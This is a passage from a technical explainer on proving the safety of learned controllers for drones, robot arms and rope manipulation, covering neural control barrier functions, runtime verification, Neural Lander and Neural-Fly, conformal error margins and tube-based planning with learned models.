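The condition only shows that a suitable action exists. To make sure the drone takes one, engineers usually add a safety filter, a run-time check that replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that meets the condition. Finding that action is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve at every step. As in the Simplex architecture, the controller then needs no proof.

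### Why limited thrust makes barriers hard to find

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a wall at speed w, and p is its distance from the wall. The obvious barrier, h = p, does not work. The rotors can change the speed but not the position directly, so p falls at the rate w whatever the drone does at that moment. The barrier has to allow for stopping distance, like the car-following rule described earlier:

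h = p − w²/(2B)

where B is again the strongest possible braking. Under full braking h stays constant, so the condition holds, but only if the drone can really brake that hard.

A drone has no single value of B. Bhave and Khound (2026) point out in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* that a drone rising towards an obstacle can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it. From 2 metres per second, it needs at least 20 centimetres to stop. A drone descending at the same speed can stop in 10 centimetres if its rotors can lift three times its weight. To brake sideways, a drone must first tilt, and it keeps moving while it tilts. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on the tilt and rotation rate as well as the distance and speed.

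Engineers can design such barriers by hand. Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) did so for the full quadrotor equations in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, and their quadrotor avoided obstacles in simulation and in real flights. The barrier is "fourth-order" because a torque changes the rotation rate first, then the tilt, then the speed and then the position. The general method for constructing these higher-order barriers does not guarantee that the motors are strong enough to meet the barrier condition in every state.

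### Proving that a neural barrier is valid

A network can learn a more complicated barrier from examples of safe and unsafe states, but training checks the barrier condition only at sampled states, so a separate proof must still show that it holds throughout the safe set.

The bends in a ReLU network add a difficulty, which Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, show with a two-variable system:

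rate of x₁ = x₁ + u, rate of x₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂

The proposed barrier is h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, so the safe set is a diamond. Everywhere on its edge except at the corners, some action u meets the barrier condition. Just to the right of the top corner, u must be about −5 or lower, and just to the left it must be about 5 or higher. At the corner, x₂ rises at a rate of 5 whatever u is, so the state leaves the diamond. A verifier that checked only the smooth parts of the edge would wrongly accept this barrier.

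Their exact method finds every linear piece of the network that meets the edge of the safe set, then checks each piece and each place where pieces meet. For an aircraft with three state variables avoiding a tree trunk, checking a barrier with 32 units per layer took 273 seconds. For a spacecraft with six state variables, checking a barrier of the same width with one more layer took 13,906 seconds and involved more than 207,000 pieces. They conclude that the number of state variables affects computation time most.

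Later work has reduced this computation in several ways. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) trains the barrier to have fewer pieces at the edge of the safe set. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that if the controller is fixed in advance, the verifier can check each piece without also checking every combination of pieces that meet. Their test can also prove that a barrier is wrong, which earlier methods for ReLU barriers could not do. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend bound propagation to the network's slope, which lets them verify smooth networks as well as ReLU ones, and larger networks than exact logical solvers can handle.

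### One barrier for many obstacle maps

These proofs apply to one arrangement of obstacles, so moving even one obstacle requires a new proof. Bhave and Khound instead train a barrier for a single spherical obstacle, using the drone's position and motion relative to it. On a map with four obstacles, the safety filter evaluates the same barrier four times, once per obstacle, and searches for an action that meets all four conditions.

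For this to be valid, the relative measurements must be enough to predict how they will change. Distance, speed and tilt relative to the obstacle aren't enough, because they don't show whether the obstacle is above or below the drone, which affects how hard the drone can brake. The barrier can still be valid if it is designed for the worst case of whatever is missing. Bhave and Khound prove that a barrier satisfying the condition throughout a region of relative states satisfies it there for every obstacle on every map. The drone then stays safe until it leaves the checked region, as long as some allowed action always meets all the conditions together.

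They compared a barrier that ignored the obstacle's direction with one that included it, using a planar aircraft flying fast towards obstacles from below. Across the 65 starts from which braking alone could have prevented a collision, the aircraft collided 16 times with the first barrier and 5 times with the second. When it approached from above, where braking is stronger, there was no clear difference.

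None of the three barriers in the study has a complete proof:

| System | State variables | How the barrier condition was checked | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass moving in a plane | 4 | Proof for each of 1,583 random small boxes | 99.62% |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | Proof for each of 1,431 random small boxes | 97.20% |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Calculation at individual sampled states | 99.98%; 99.06% at hover |

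For the first two systems, each box that passed has a proof, but these boxes cover only a tiny part of the region. Covering the whole region with boxes of the size used for the point mass would take more than a hundred billion boxes. A complete proof is impossible for that barrier because the condition is false at about one in 2,000 sampled points. The quadrotor has no proof for any region, only evidence from sampling and simulation.

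In the simulations, each system flew from 12 starting points on each of 24 maps with one to four obstacles, and none of its 288 runs ended in a collision. The quadrotor also had no collisions in 288 runs on 24 new maps not used to develop the controller, and this was true with either of two extra checks. Both checks simulate the proposed action before the drone takes it and can replace it with braking. One simulates the action for a single step, and the other also simulates 26 steps of braking afterward.

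With the barrier but without the extra checks, 5 of 576 quadrotor runs ended in a collision. Without the barrier, 10 of 288 runs using one check and 23 of 288 using another did. Even with both the barrier and the checks, a few runs entered the safety margin around an obstacle, by up to 25 centimetres. The theory assumes continuous control, but the simulated drone holds each action for 0.05 seconds, long enough for h to become negative.

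When the quadrotor started from rest, a cautious hand-designed barrier combined with the longer check was just as safe as the learned barrier and reached the goal slightly more often. The learned barrier did better when the quadrotor started at speed close to an obstacle. It classed 48 of 288 such starts as safe, and none of them led to a collision. The cautious hand-designed barrier accepted 27, also without a collision. A less cautious setting of the hand-designed barrier accepted 234, of which 83 ended in a collision.

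### Checking the barrier during flight

A drone visits only a small part of its safe set on any one flight. With 100 grid points per variable, covering a six-variable state space takes a trillion points, while a single path takes about 100. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore checks the barrier during operation, only in the states the system could reach soon.

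At every step, their monitor computes an over-approximation of the states reachable within a chosen lookahead time, using only the limits on the controls. If this set contains no unsafe state, the flight continues. Otherwise, the monitor finds the part of the barrier's edge inside the set and checks the condition on the linear pieces there. If the condition fails on any piece, a backup takes over. The saving is smaller than the grid comparison suggests, because the monitor must cover all the motions that the controls allow, which spread out as the lookahead gets longer.

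The test simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control action every 0.1 seconds. For a barrier network with eight layers of 16 units, SEEV produced no result in two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for every network tested, even with a lookahead of 20 seconds. It raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 4 seconds, and in 164 of them with a lookahead of 20 seconds.

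This approach no longer guarantees before take-off that the whole flight will be safe, because each successful check covers only the lookahead time. When a check fails, safety depends on the backup, which Henzinger and colleagues warn may react too late if the system is already near the edge of the safe set. Their theorem also requires every check to finish within one control interval, but the published times are averages, which don't show that every check does. The satellite model is linear, whereas a drone would need reliable lookahead bounds for nonlinear motion.

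### What each guarantee costs

At the end of a finite horizon, the drone can be right in front of an obstacle and moving too fast to stop. One way to rule this out is to show that the last reachable set lies inside the starting region, because the same proof then applies again from there, with no time limit. Wu and colleagues could not show this for the planar drone, because its goal lies outside the starting region. They describe their guarantee as clearly weaker than one for all time, and rely on the simulations for the rest of the flight. Ten million simulated starts without a failure put the failure rate below about 3 in 10 million, at 95% confidence, provided that starts are drawn at random from the same region and the drone moves as it does in the simulation.

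A guarantee for all time can greatly shrink the set of allowed starting states. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) looked for regions that a system never leaves under an already trained neural controller. They trained a second, invertible network to bend a simple box into a region that suits the controller, then used alpha,beta-CROWN to prove that one step from anywhere in the region ends inside it. They found such a region for all 45 controllers they tested. For pendulums and a pole on a cart, the region's volume was between 3.7% and 150% of the volume experts had specified. For a planar aircraft with six state variables, it was at most 0.025%.

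That region is about two metres wide, as requested, but fills only about 0.3% of the smallest box around it. The aircraft can therefore start up to about a metre from the centre, but only with particular combinations of speed, tilt and rotation. A larger safe region may exist, because the method searches for any region it can prove safe, not the largest one.

The number of state variables limits both approaches, but it has limited the all-time proofs more. Wu and colleagues proved that a fitted model of a full quadrotor, with twelve variables, stays safe for 0.3 seconds. The neural barrier for a quadrotor with that many variables has no proof over any region.

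## Landing a drone with a learned model of the air near the ground

A quadrotor's equations of motion are least reliable in the last few centimetres of a landing. The ground obstructs the air that the rotors push down, which adds lift, and a controller that ignores this ground effect can leave the drone hovering just above the floor. Textbook formulas for the effect assume steady airflow, but the airflow around a moving drone is rarely steady.

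*Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) keeps the usual equations of motion and trains a network to predict only the force they miss, an approach known as residual dynamics learning. It then proves stability by hand, using a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. The proof works for a network of any size because no verifier has to search the state space, but it assumes a limit on the network's error.

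### Learning the missing force

The drone's velocity v changes according to

m dv/dt = mg + R f_u + f_a

where m is the mass, g is gravity, R is the drone's orientation and f_u is the thrust that the rotors should produce according to bench tests. The remaining force, f_a, includes ground effect and drag. The team could calculate f_a from flight recordings, because they knew or could measure every other term.

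An expert pilot flew the drone for 350 seconds to collect the training data. The first 250 seconds covered heights from 5 centimetres to 1.5 metres, and the rest consisted of random movements. A ReLU network with four hidden layers learned to predict f_a from the height, velocity, orientation and motor commands. In flight, the controller calculates the total force required, then subtracts the network's prediction to get the force the rotors should supply.

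### Spectral normalization

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2.

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix W, and all but the last then apply the ReLU. The most that W can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, σ(W). The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. A network with n weight matrices therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₙ). Spectral normalization rescales every matrix during training:

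W̄ = γ^(1/n) · W / σ(W)

Each matrix now stretches vectors by at most γ^(1/n), so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ, a bound the engineer chooses.

The limit is sound but can be loose. Suppose one matrix stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 3 and halves the second, and the next matrix halves the first and doubles the second. The product of their largest singular values is 6, but together they stretch no vector by more than a factor of 1.5. Normalization can therefore make a network flatter than it needs to be.

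Training code can estimate σ(W) by power iteration, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction that W stretches most. The estimate approaches σ(W) from below, so stopping early can leave the network slightly steeper than intended. For matrices this small, an engineer can calculate the exact value after training.

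### Finding the motor command

The force from the air depends on how fast the rotors spin, so the motor command u appears on both sides of its own equation:

u = B⁻¹ [needed force − f̂(x, u)]

Here f̂ is the network's prediction, x is the drone's state, and B converts motor commands into forces. The full equation also includes the torques. The controller solves the equation by putting the previous command into the right side to get the next command on the left.

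Suppose the drone needs 10 newtons of lift and the ground effect adds half of whatever the rotors produce. Starting from a guess of 10, the commands are 5, 7.5, 6.25, 6.88 and so on, settling at 6.67. If the ground effect instead added twice the rotors' thrust, the commands would be −10, 30, −50 and so on, growing in magnitude without limit.

The commands converge whenever σ(B⁻¹) · L < 1, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. Each repetition then shrinks the distance between any two candidate commands, so there is exactly one solution. Spectral normalization lets the engineer choose L small enough to satisfy this condition.

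### The stability theorem

The proof tracks a combined error,

s = velocity error + Λ × position error

where Λ is a positive gain. When s is zero, the velocity error always points back towards the planned path, and the position error dies away. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The planned positions, velocities and accelerations are bounded.
2. The motor command changes by at most ρ‖s‖ from one update to the next, for a small number ρ.
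3. The network's prediction is never wrong by more than ε, for any state and command in a fixed region.

If the feedback gain K is greater than Lρ, then

‖s(t)‖ ≤ ‖s(0)‖ e^(−(K − Lρ)t/m) + ε/(K − Lρ)

and the position error shrinks exponentially to a ball of radius

ε / (Λ(K − Lρ))

The Lyapunov function is ½m‖s‖². Feedback reduces s with a force of at least K‖s‖, while the network's error opposes it with a force of at most ε. The controller also introduces an error by evaluating the network at the previous command instead of the current one. The second assumption limits the change in command to ρ‖s‖, so the Lipschitz limit L keeps this error to at most Lρ‖s‖. The combined error s therefore shrinks whenever (K − Lρ)‖s‖ is greater than ε.

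Taken literally, the second assumption is too strict. It allows no change of command when s is zero, but a drone flying perfectly along a path with changing acceleration has to adjust its thrust. Shi and colleagues' argument for the assumption supports a weaker claim, that the change between updates stays below a small constant. If the assumption allows a change of up to ρ‖s‖ + c, the theorem holds, and the only change to the result is that ε + Lc replaces ε in the size of the ball.

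The theorem also covers only the drone's position. It assumes that a separate, faster controller tilts the drone as commanded.

### The landing tests

The team flew a 1.47 kg Intel Aero drone in a room with 17 motion-capture cameras. The baseline was the same controller without the network. Each controller had to take off, rise to one metre and land. Across ten flights, the network reduced the height error at landing from 13 centimetres to zero and cut sideways drift by as much as 90%.

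In a second test, the drone flew an ellipse that passed low over a table and off its edge, where the ground effect suddenly disappears. The team collected new data for this test and added the drone's horizontal position to the network's inputs. The height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres.

A simpler, linear model reduced the height error, but not enough to land the drone. A network without spectral normalization sometimes produced unexpected commands that led to a crash.

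### Neural-Fly: adapting to the wind

A network trained in still air cannot predict the force of a wind it has never met. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, therefore split the missing force into two factors:

f ≈ φ(x) a

The network φ describes how the force depends on the drone's motion in any wind. The coefficients a describe the present wind. There are only twelve, four for each direction of force, and the controller updates them 50 times a second.

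The training data were 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. A drone leans into the wind, so φ could learn to identify each wind from the tilt and memorize a separate output for it. To discourage this, the team trained a second network to predict the wind from φ's outputs, and penalized φ when the predictions were accurate.

In flight, the coefficients respond to both the error in the predicted force and the tracking error. Adapting to the force error alone can make the loop unstable. In the proof, a wrong coefficient adds a term to the rate of change of the Lyapunov function that could be positive, and the tracking-error part of the update adds exactly the opposite term. After the two cancel, the function decreases until the position error is at most

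sup over t of [ C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖η‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖) ]

Here d is the error that remains even with the best coefficients, η is the noise in the measured force, and da/dt reflects how fast the wind changes. The constant λ sets how strongly the update pulls the coefficients towards zero. This pull keeps them stable when the flight provides little information about some of them, but the term λ‖a‖ keeps the bound above zero even in a steady wind with perfect measurements.

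Spectral normalization has a smaller role here. The network again takes the previous motor command as an input, and O'Connell and colleagues rely on the Neural Lander argument for convergence. The slope of the predicted force now also depends on the coefficients *a*, so the argument holds only if they stay small enough.

The test drone weighed about 2.6 kg and flew six laps of a 2.5-metre-wide figure-eight in front of a wall of 1,296 fans. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres. INDI and L1 are established methods that use no network to estimate the missing force during flight, and "No network" is Neural-Fly's adaptation with φ held constant.

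| Wind (m/s) | Integral control | INDI | L1 | No network | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 21.3 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| 8.5, varying by 2.4 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, including winds faster than any in training. Its advantage over the best method without a network fell from 31% in still air to 14% at 12.1 metres per second, about twice the fastest training wind. A version of φ trained on a smaller drone did nearly as well, with errors from 3.4 to 9.4 centimetres. In another test, the 85-centimetre-wide drone flew through 110-centimetre gates in a wind of 3.1 metres per second.

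### The unproved number

Neither theorem guarantees that the drone will fit through such a gate, because nobody has proved a numerical bound on the learning error. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) singles out this error bound, ε, as the strongest of Neural Lander's assumptions. If the gains are K = 5 and Λ = 2, and Lρ is negligible, an error of up to 1 newton gives a ball of 10 centimetres, and an error of up to 3 newtons gives one of 30 centimetres. Shi and colleagues give no value for ε. Flight recordings can show that ε is at least as large as the worst error observed, but they can't rule out a larger value.

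The theorem also holds without a network. If the prediction is set to zero, ε becomes the largest force the air can exert, and the error still shrinks to a ball. The network improves the guarantee only if its worst error is smaller than that force. O'Connell and colleagues prove that some product φ(x)a can approximate any sufficiently smooth force as closely as desired, but their proof does not show that training produced a good approximation.

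Spectral normalization does not make the network accurate either. Shi and colleagues found that the normalized network's predictions stayed smooth for descents faster than any in training, but a smooth prediction can still be wrong. A strict limit on the slope even makes some error unavoidable at the edge of the table, where the real force changes abruptly. If one also knows how fast the real force can change, the limit does help to estimate the error at states near one where it was measured. The next section covers such estimates.

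In *Neural-ESO*, Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the learned force is wrong. They trained a network on ordinary landings, then used it in two unfamiliar situations, landing beside a slope and flying fast figure-eights near the ground. "Observer" in the table is a standard method that estimates the missing force from the difference between expected and actual motion. Neural-ESO adds the network's prediction and uses the observer to correct it. The figures are mean height errors in centimetres over five runs.

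| Controller | Ordinary landing | Beside a slope | Fast, near the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic feedback | 10.95 | Not reported | 4.08 |
| Feedback and network, as in Neural Lander | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| Feedback and observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| Neural-ESO | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |

In the fast flights, the drone was less accurate with the network than with basic feedback alone. Retraining Neural-ESO on 30 seconds of the new flights cut its error to 0.89 centimetres. There were only five runs, and some of the results varied widely, but the fast flights show that a learned force model can make a drone less accurate outside its training conditions.

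A Lipschitz limit of 1 gave the best ordinary landings, but a limit of 0.5 was better beside the slope, with an error of 0.63 centimetres. A limit of 0.2 made the network too flat to learn the ground effect well, and a limit of 2 was worse than 1 in both tests.

### Replacing the assumption

The Neural-ESO proof assumes a limit L₁ on how fast the real disturbance changes, rather than a bound on the network's error. It also assumes a limit on how fast the commands change, which the software enforces. Under these assumptions, the observer can keep up with the network's errors. But L₁ is also an assumed number, and the proof bounds how fast the network's error changes by adding the network's own rate of change to L₁, so the guaranteed error is smallest with no network. The theorem limits the harm that a network can do, and the evidence that the network helps comes from the flights.

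Other methods replace the fixed bound with one that holds with a specified probability. *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (Colombo, Beckers and Giribet, 2026) derives such a bound from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, and uses it to set the feedback gains. Where the model is accurate, the drone can make gentler corrections and still meet the same tracking limit.

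In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) learn the missing force during flight. Their method uses conformal prediction to update an error margin ten times a second, giving recent errors the most weight. A safety filter then assumes the worst force within that margin. They flew a 38-gram quadrotor around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. Weighting recent errors reduces the effect of a changing wind on the stated probability that the error stays within the margin, but does not remove it. That probability also applies to only one prediction at a time, so a 95% margin updated ten times a second could fail about once every two seconds.

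Hirano and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, cover a whole flight of K steps by dividing the allowed failure probability by K and requiring each step to meet that smaller probability. This widens the margins and still assumes that the calibration data resemble the flight. They tested the method on a flapping-wing drone, with a learned model of its entire motion.

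Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, drop the assumption that past and future flights are alike. Their method, tested on a simulated quadcopter, compares predicted and actual motion over a short window and widens the error margin whenever the error exceeds it. To bound the error at any instant using the accumulated error q over the window, they again assume a maximum rate of change, L_d. An error that peaks at D takes at least D/L_d seconds to build up from zero, so it contributes at least D²/(2L_d) to the total. For a small enough q, D is therefore at most √(2L_d q). The guarantee covers only the long-run fraction of windows in which the margin holds, so the failures could all occur in the last second of a landing.

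## Arms, drones and rope with unknown dynamics: bounding the error of a learned model

Neural Lander uses a network to predict one missing force and Newton's laws to compute the rest of the motion. For an arm with worn joints, or a rope sliding across a table, engineers may have no reliable equations, so a network has to predict the entire next state. A theorem about the resulting control loop then applies to the network's predictions rather than to the real system. Suppose it proves that the predicted arm stops 2 centimetres from a person. If the real arm travels 3 centimetres further than predicted, it hits the person even though the proof is correct.

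Most published work proves a guarantee only for the model, as ten Voorde argues in the master's thesis *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions* (2024). To extend the guarantee to the robot, an engineer also needs a bound on the model's one-step error, a way to calculate how that error accumulates, and some assurance that the robot stays in the region where the bound holds.

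### How a small error grows

Let F be the real closed loop and F̂ the learned one. Suppose their predictions for one step never differ by more than ε, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of F̂. Both start in the same state. If e_k is the distance between the real state x_k and the predicted state x̂_k after k steps, then

e_{k+1} = ‖F(x_k) − F̂(x̂_k)‖ ≤ ‖F(x_k) − F̂(x_k)‖ + ‖F̂(x_k) − F̂(x̂_k)‖ ≤ ε + L e_k

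Each step adds a new error of at most ε and multiplies the old one by at most L. Adding these up gives

e_k ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) = ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply kε if L is exactly 1. With ε = 0.01, the bound after 20 steps is about 1.87 for L = 1.2 and 0.2 for L = 1. For L = 0.8 it stays below 0.05 however long the robot runs. To get a bound of 0.05 after 20 steps with L = 1.2, the model would have to be 37 times more accurate.

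L depends on the controller as well as the model. For the learned model x' = 1.2x + u, L is 1.2 if the robot plays back a fixed list of commands. The feedback u = −0.4x changes the loop to x' = 0.8x and lowers L to 0.8. The network and its one-step error are the same in both cases, but the model is useful for long predictions only with the feedback.

Ten Voorde's measurements show the same effect in a simulated cart that balances a pole. The controller corrects the pole's angle but ignores the cart's position. For the best network, the typical one-step error was 0.0026 radians in the angle and 0.0019 metres in the position. Over predictions of 20 steps, the average error was 1.8 times as large in the angle and 12 times as large in the position.

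However, the error bound ε has to hold at every state the real robot reaches and for every action it takes. A weak controller lets the robot drift to states far from the training data, where the model may be less accurate, and an aggressive controller can command actions that the data do not include.

### A trusted domain around the data

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, estimate ε from data and plan only where the estimate applies. Let f be the real motion and g the learned model, so that f − g is the model's error. At a training point the error is known, because the data include the real next state. If L is now the Lipschitz constant of f − g, the error at any other state and action is at most

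error at the nearest training point + L × distance to that point

The trusted domain is the set of all states and actions within a distance r of a training point. Throughout it,

ε = L b + e

where e is the largest training error in the domain and b is the largest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest training point. In a one-dimensional example in the paper, L is 0.192, b is 0.363 and e is 0.116, which gives an ε of 0.186.

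This needs an upper limit on L, which sampling cannot supply directly because the steepest slope between sampled points may be lower than the true maximum but never higher. Knuth and colleagues therefore extrapolate with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict extremes such as rare floods. They draw many batches of random pairs of points and record the steepest slope in each batch. As the batches get larger, the distribution of these maxima approaches one of three standard shapes, of which only the reverse Weibull has an upper limit. If that shape fits the recorded slopes, its upper limit is the estimate of L. They then add 1.96 standard errors, so that the result should be at least L with probability 97.5%. For their quadrotor, the estimate was 0.205 and the added margin 0.011.

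That probability is exact only for infinitely large batches, and passing the test of fit shows only that the slopes do not clearly contradict the assumed shape. A sudden change in a thin slice of the domain, such as when a fingertip touches a table, may not show up in the samples. The estimate for one of the arm experiments used 275 extra data points. These make only 137 pairs if each point appears once, so the batches must have been small or must have overlapped.

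### Planning inside the domain

The planner grows a tree of possible paths from the start by trying random actions in the learned model. It keeps a new branch only if the state and action are at least ε inside the trusted domain and no obstacle is within ε of the next state. The domain condition is easy to check when L is below 1, because enlarging r then raises ε by less than r grows, so ε is smaller than r once r is large enough. A single training point within r − ε of the planned state and action is then enough to show that everything within ε of them is in the domain.

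The planner also requires that the robot can correct its error in one step. At each step, the controller solves for the action that would take the learned model from the robot's actual state exactly to the next planned state. The real robot then lands within ε of that state. Because each correction starts from the actual state, errors never accumulate. In the formula above, the learned loop has a Lipschitz constant of zero. This works only if the robot has at least as many independent controls as state variables, as does an arm whose joint speeds can be commanded directly. The quadrotor in the experiments is idealized, with six state variables (position and orientation) and six velocity commands. A real quadrotor has only four rotors, so it does not meet the condition.

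The published proof has a gap here. The bound ε applies only if the corrected action is also in the trusted domain, but the planner checks only a margin of ε around the planned action. In the quadrotor model, each velocity command lasts 0.1 seconds, so correcting a position error of 0.134 can take an extra velocity of 1.34, while the training commands range only from −1 to 1. The theorem therefore needs a wider margin for actions. In the quadrotor runs tabulated below, the errors were less than a tenth of the bound, so the corrections needed were much smaller. Errors in the other two systems sometimes came much closer to their bounds.

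All the experiments were simulations. The baseline was the same type of planner without the checks on the domain and the correcting action. The table gives the largest distance between the planned and actual states when the controller corrected errors during execution.

| System | Runs | ε | Mean, with checks | Worst, with checks | Mean, baseline | Worst, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test system | 70 | 0.215 | 0.099 | 0.199 | 8.7 | 15.2 |
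| Quadrotor | 100 | 0.134 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 10.6 | 153 |
| Seven-joint Kuka arm | 25 | 0.111 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 1.27 |

With the checks, no run exceeded the bound. In the two-variable system, the mean error rose from 0.099 to 12.8 when the robot played back the planned commands without feedback. For the baseline quadrotor, feedback instead raised the mean error from 4.3 to 10.6, because the controller computed its corrections from a model that was badly wrong where the robot was flying.

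In tests with obstacles, the quadrotor followed 500 different plans and the arm followed 20 plans for moving from below a table to above it, all without a collision. At 95% confidence, the formula for failure-free trials puts the failure rate below 0.6% for the quadrotor and 13.9% for the arm, but only for these tasks. Knuth and colleagues show baseline plans that ended in collisions but give no collision rate for the baseline. The arm's worst error in this test was 0.107, just under its bound of 0.111, which leaves little room for an underestimate of L. The arm's collision check also only samples positions within ε of the plan, so even a correct L would not complete the proof.

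The method estimates three Lipschitz constants, one for the model's error and two for parts of the model. If the estimates are independent, all three are high enough with probability 0.975³, or about 93%. This is a probability over the random samples behind the estimates, which the engineer draws once, and not the share of flights that are safe. Apart from the gaps above, every later plan is safe if all three estimates are high enough, but if one is too low, the same plan may fail every time the robot tries it.

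### A tube whose width depends on the model error

Most robots have fewer controls than state variables, so they can't return to their plan in one step. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) replaces the one-step correction with a learned contraction controller, which brings the robot back to its path at an exponential rate λ while model error pushes it away. These two effects determine the size of a tube around the plan, and the robot stays inside it if the estimated constants are right.

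The tube's radius R changes at a rate of at most

dR/dt = −λR + κ(e_plan + L(R + ū))

Here e_plan is the bound on the model's error at the planned state and action, calculated from nearby data as before. The term L(R + ū) is added because the model's error can be larger where the robot actually operates, which may be up to R from the planned state and up to ū from the planned action. The constant κ is at least 1 and reflects how unevenly the contraction metric weights different directions.

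Collecting the terms in R gives a guaranteed recovery rate of λ − κL instead of λ. When feedback is proportional to the tracking error, so that ū = δR, the rate falls further, to λ − κL(1 + δ). A model whose error varies steeply from place to place can therefore cancel the controller's contraction. Chou and colleagues penalize steep changes in the error when they train the dynamics model. They train the controller's contraction metric afterwards, because training everything together tended to produce a valid metric for a very inaccurate model.

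The planner again grows a tree of paths. It computes the tube along each candidate branch and rejects the branch if the tube touches an obstacle or comes too close to the edge of the trusted domain. This time the margin includes ū as well as R, which closes the gap in the earlier proof. Branches through regions with little data have wide tubes and are often rejected, so the remaining plans tend to stay where the model is accurate.

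The tests covered a car with four state variables, a planar quadrotor with six, and a rope with 22, all simulated. The rope has ten stretchable links and lies on a surface. The robot sets the velocity of one end and has to drag the other end to a target without the rope touching an obstacle. Friction along the whole rope affects where the far end goes. The 41,000 training points came from three demonstrations and random variations on them.

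The baselines replaced the distance-based error bound with the average or largest training error, allowed plans to leave the trusted domain, or did both. The table shows how many runs left their computed tube.

| Error bound | Plan stays in the domain | Car, 50 tasks | Quadrotor, 65 tasks | Rope, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error | Yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |
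| Largest training error | Yes | 0, but no plan for 19 tasks | No plan for any task | 6 |
| Largest training error | No | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Distance-based | No | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The largest training error is too high an error bound in some cases and too low in others. For the quadrotor, it was so high that the tubes became too wide for the planner to find a plan. For the rope, it was too low, because the model's error can be larger between the data points than at any of them. The last row shows that the distance-based bound is not enough by itself either, because its Lipschitz constant is estimated inside the domain and the true one may be much larger outside.

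The guaranteed tubes can grow much wider than the actual tracking errors, which averaged 0.005 for the quadrotor and 0.013 for the rope. With the constants published for the quadrotor (λ = 0.09, L = 0.007, κ = 7.3 and δ = 1.96), the rate of recovery λ − κL(1 + δ) is about −0.06 per second. Because this rate is negative, the tube keeps growing, just as the k-step bound does when L is above 1. If e_plan is a constant 0.001, the radius reaches 0.1 after 10 seconds and 0.28 after 20. The rope's rate is positive, at 0.02 per second, but the rope's controller is checked only for tracking errors up to 0.105. The tube would reach that limit after about 11 seconds even if e_plan were zero throughout the plan.

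Chou and colleagues also use extreme value theory for the contraction condition. Harapanahalli and colleagues proved their contraction condition by bounding it over whole regions of states, but halving every side of a 22-dimensional box once would produce more than four million pieces. Sampling avoids this subdivision but doesn't provide a proof. The quadrotor's guarantee depends on five estimates, each meant to hold with probability 97.5%, and the paper's rule for combining them gives an overall probability of about 88%. Ten rope runs without a failure add little evidence, since they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

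### Treating the error as noise

Another approach adds random noise to the learned model and calculates the probability that the noisy model stays safe. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, study the loop

x' = F̂(x) + v

where v is drawn afresh at every step from a bell curve with a known spread. They look for a function B that is never negative, is at most η at every allowed start, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and satisfies

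E[B(x')] ≤ B(x) + β for every safe x

where E is the average over the noise. The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least

1 − (η + βN)

To see why, consider B(x_k) + β(N − k) after k steps. It starts at η + βN or less, is never negative, and on average does not rise. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves the same way, and a gambler who starts with 10 pounds has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 100. Here the target is 1, so the chance of reaching it is at most η + βN. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the loop is safe for 50 steps with probability at least 94%, but by 990 steps the bound on the chance of failure reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

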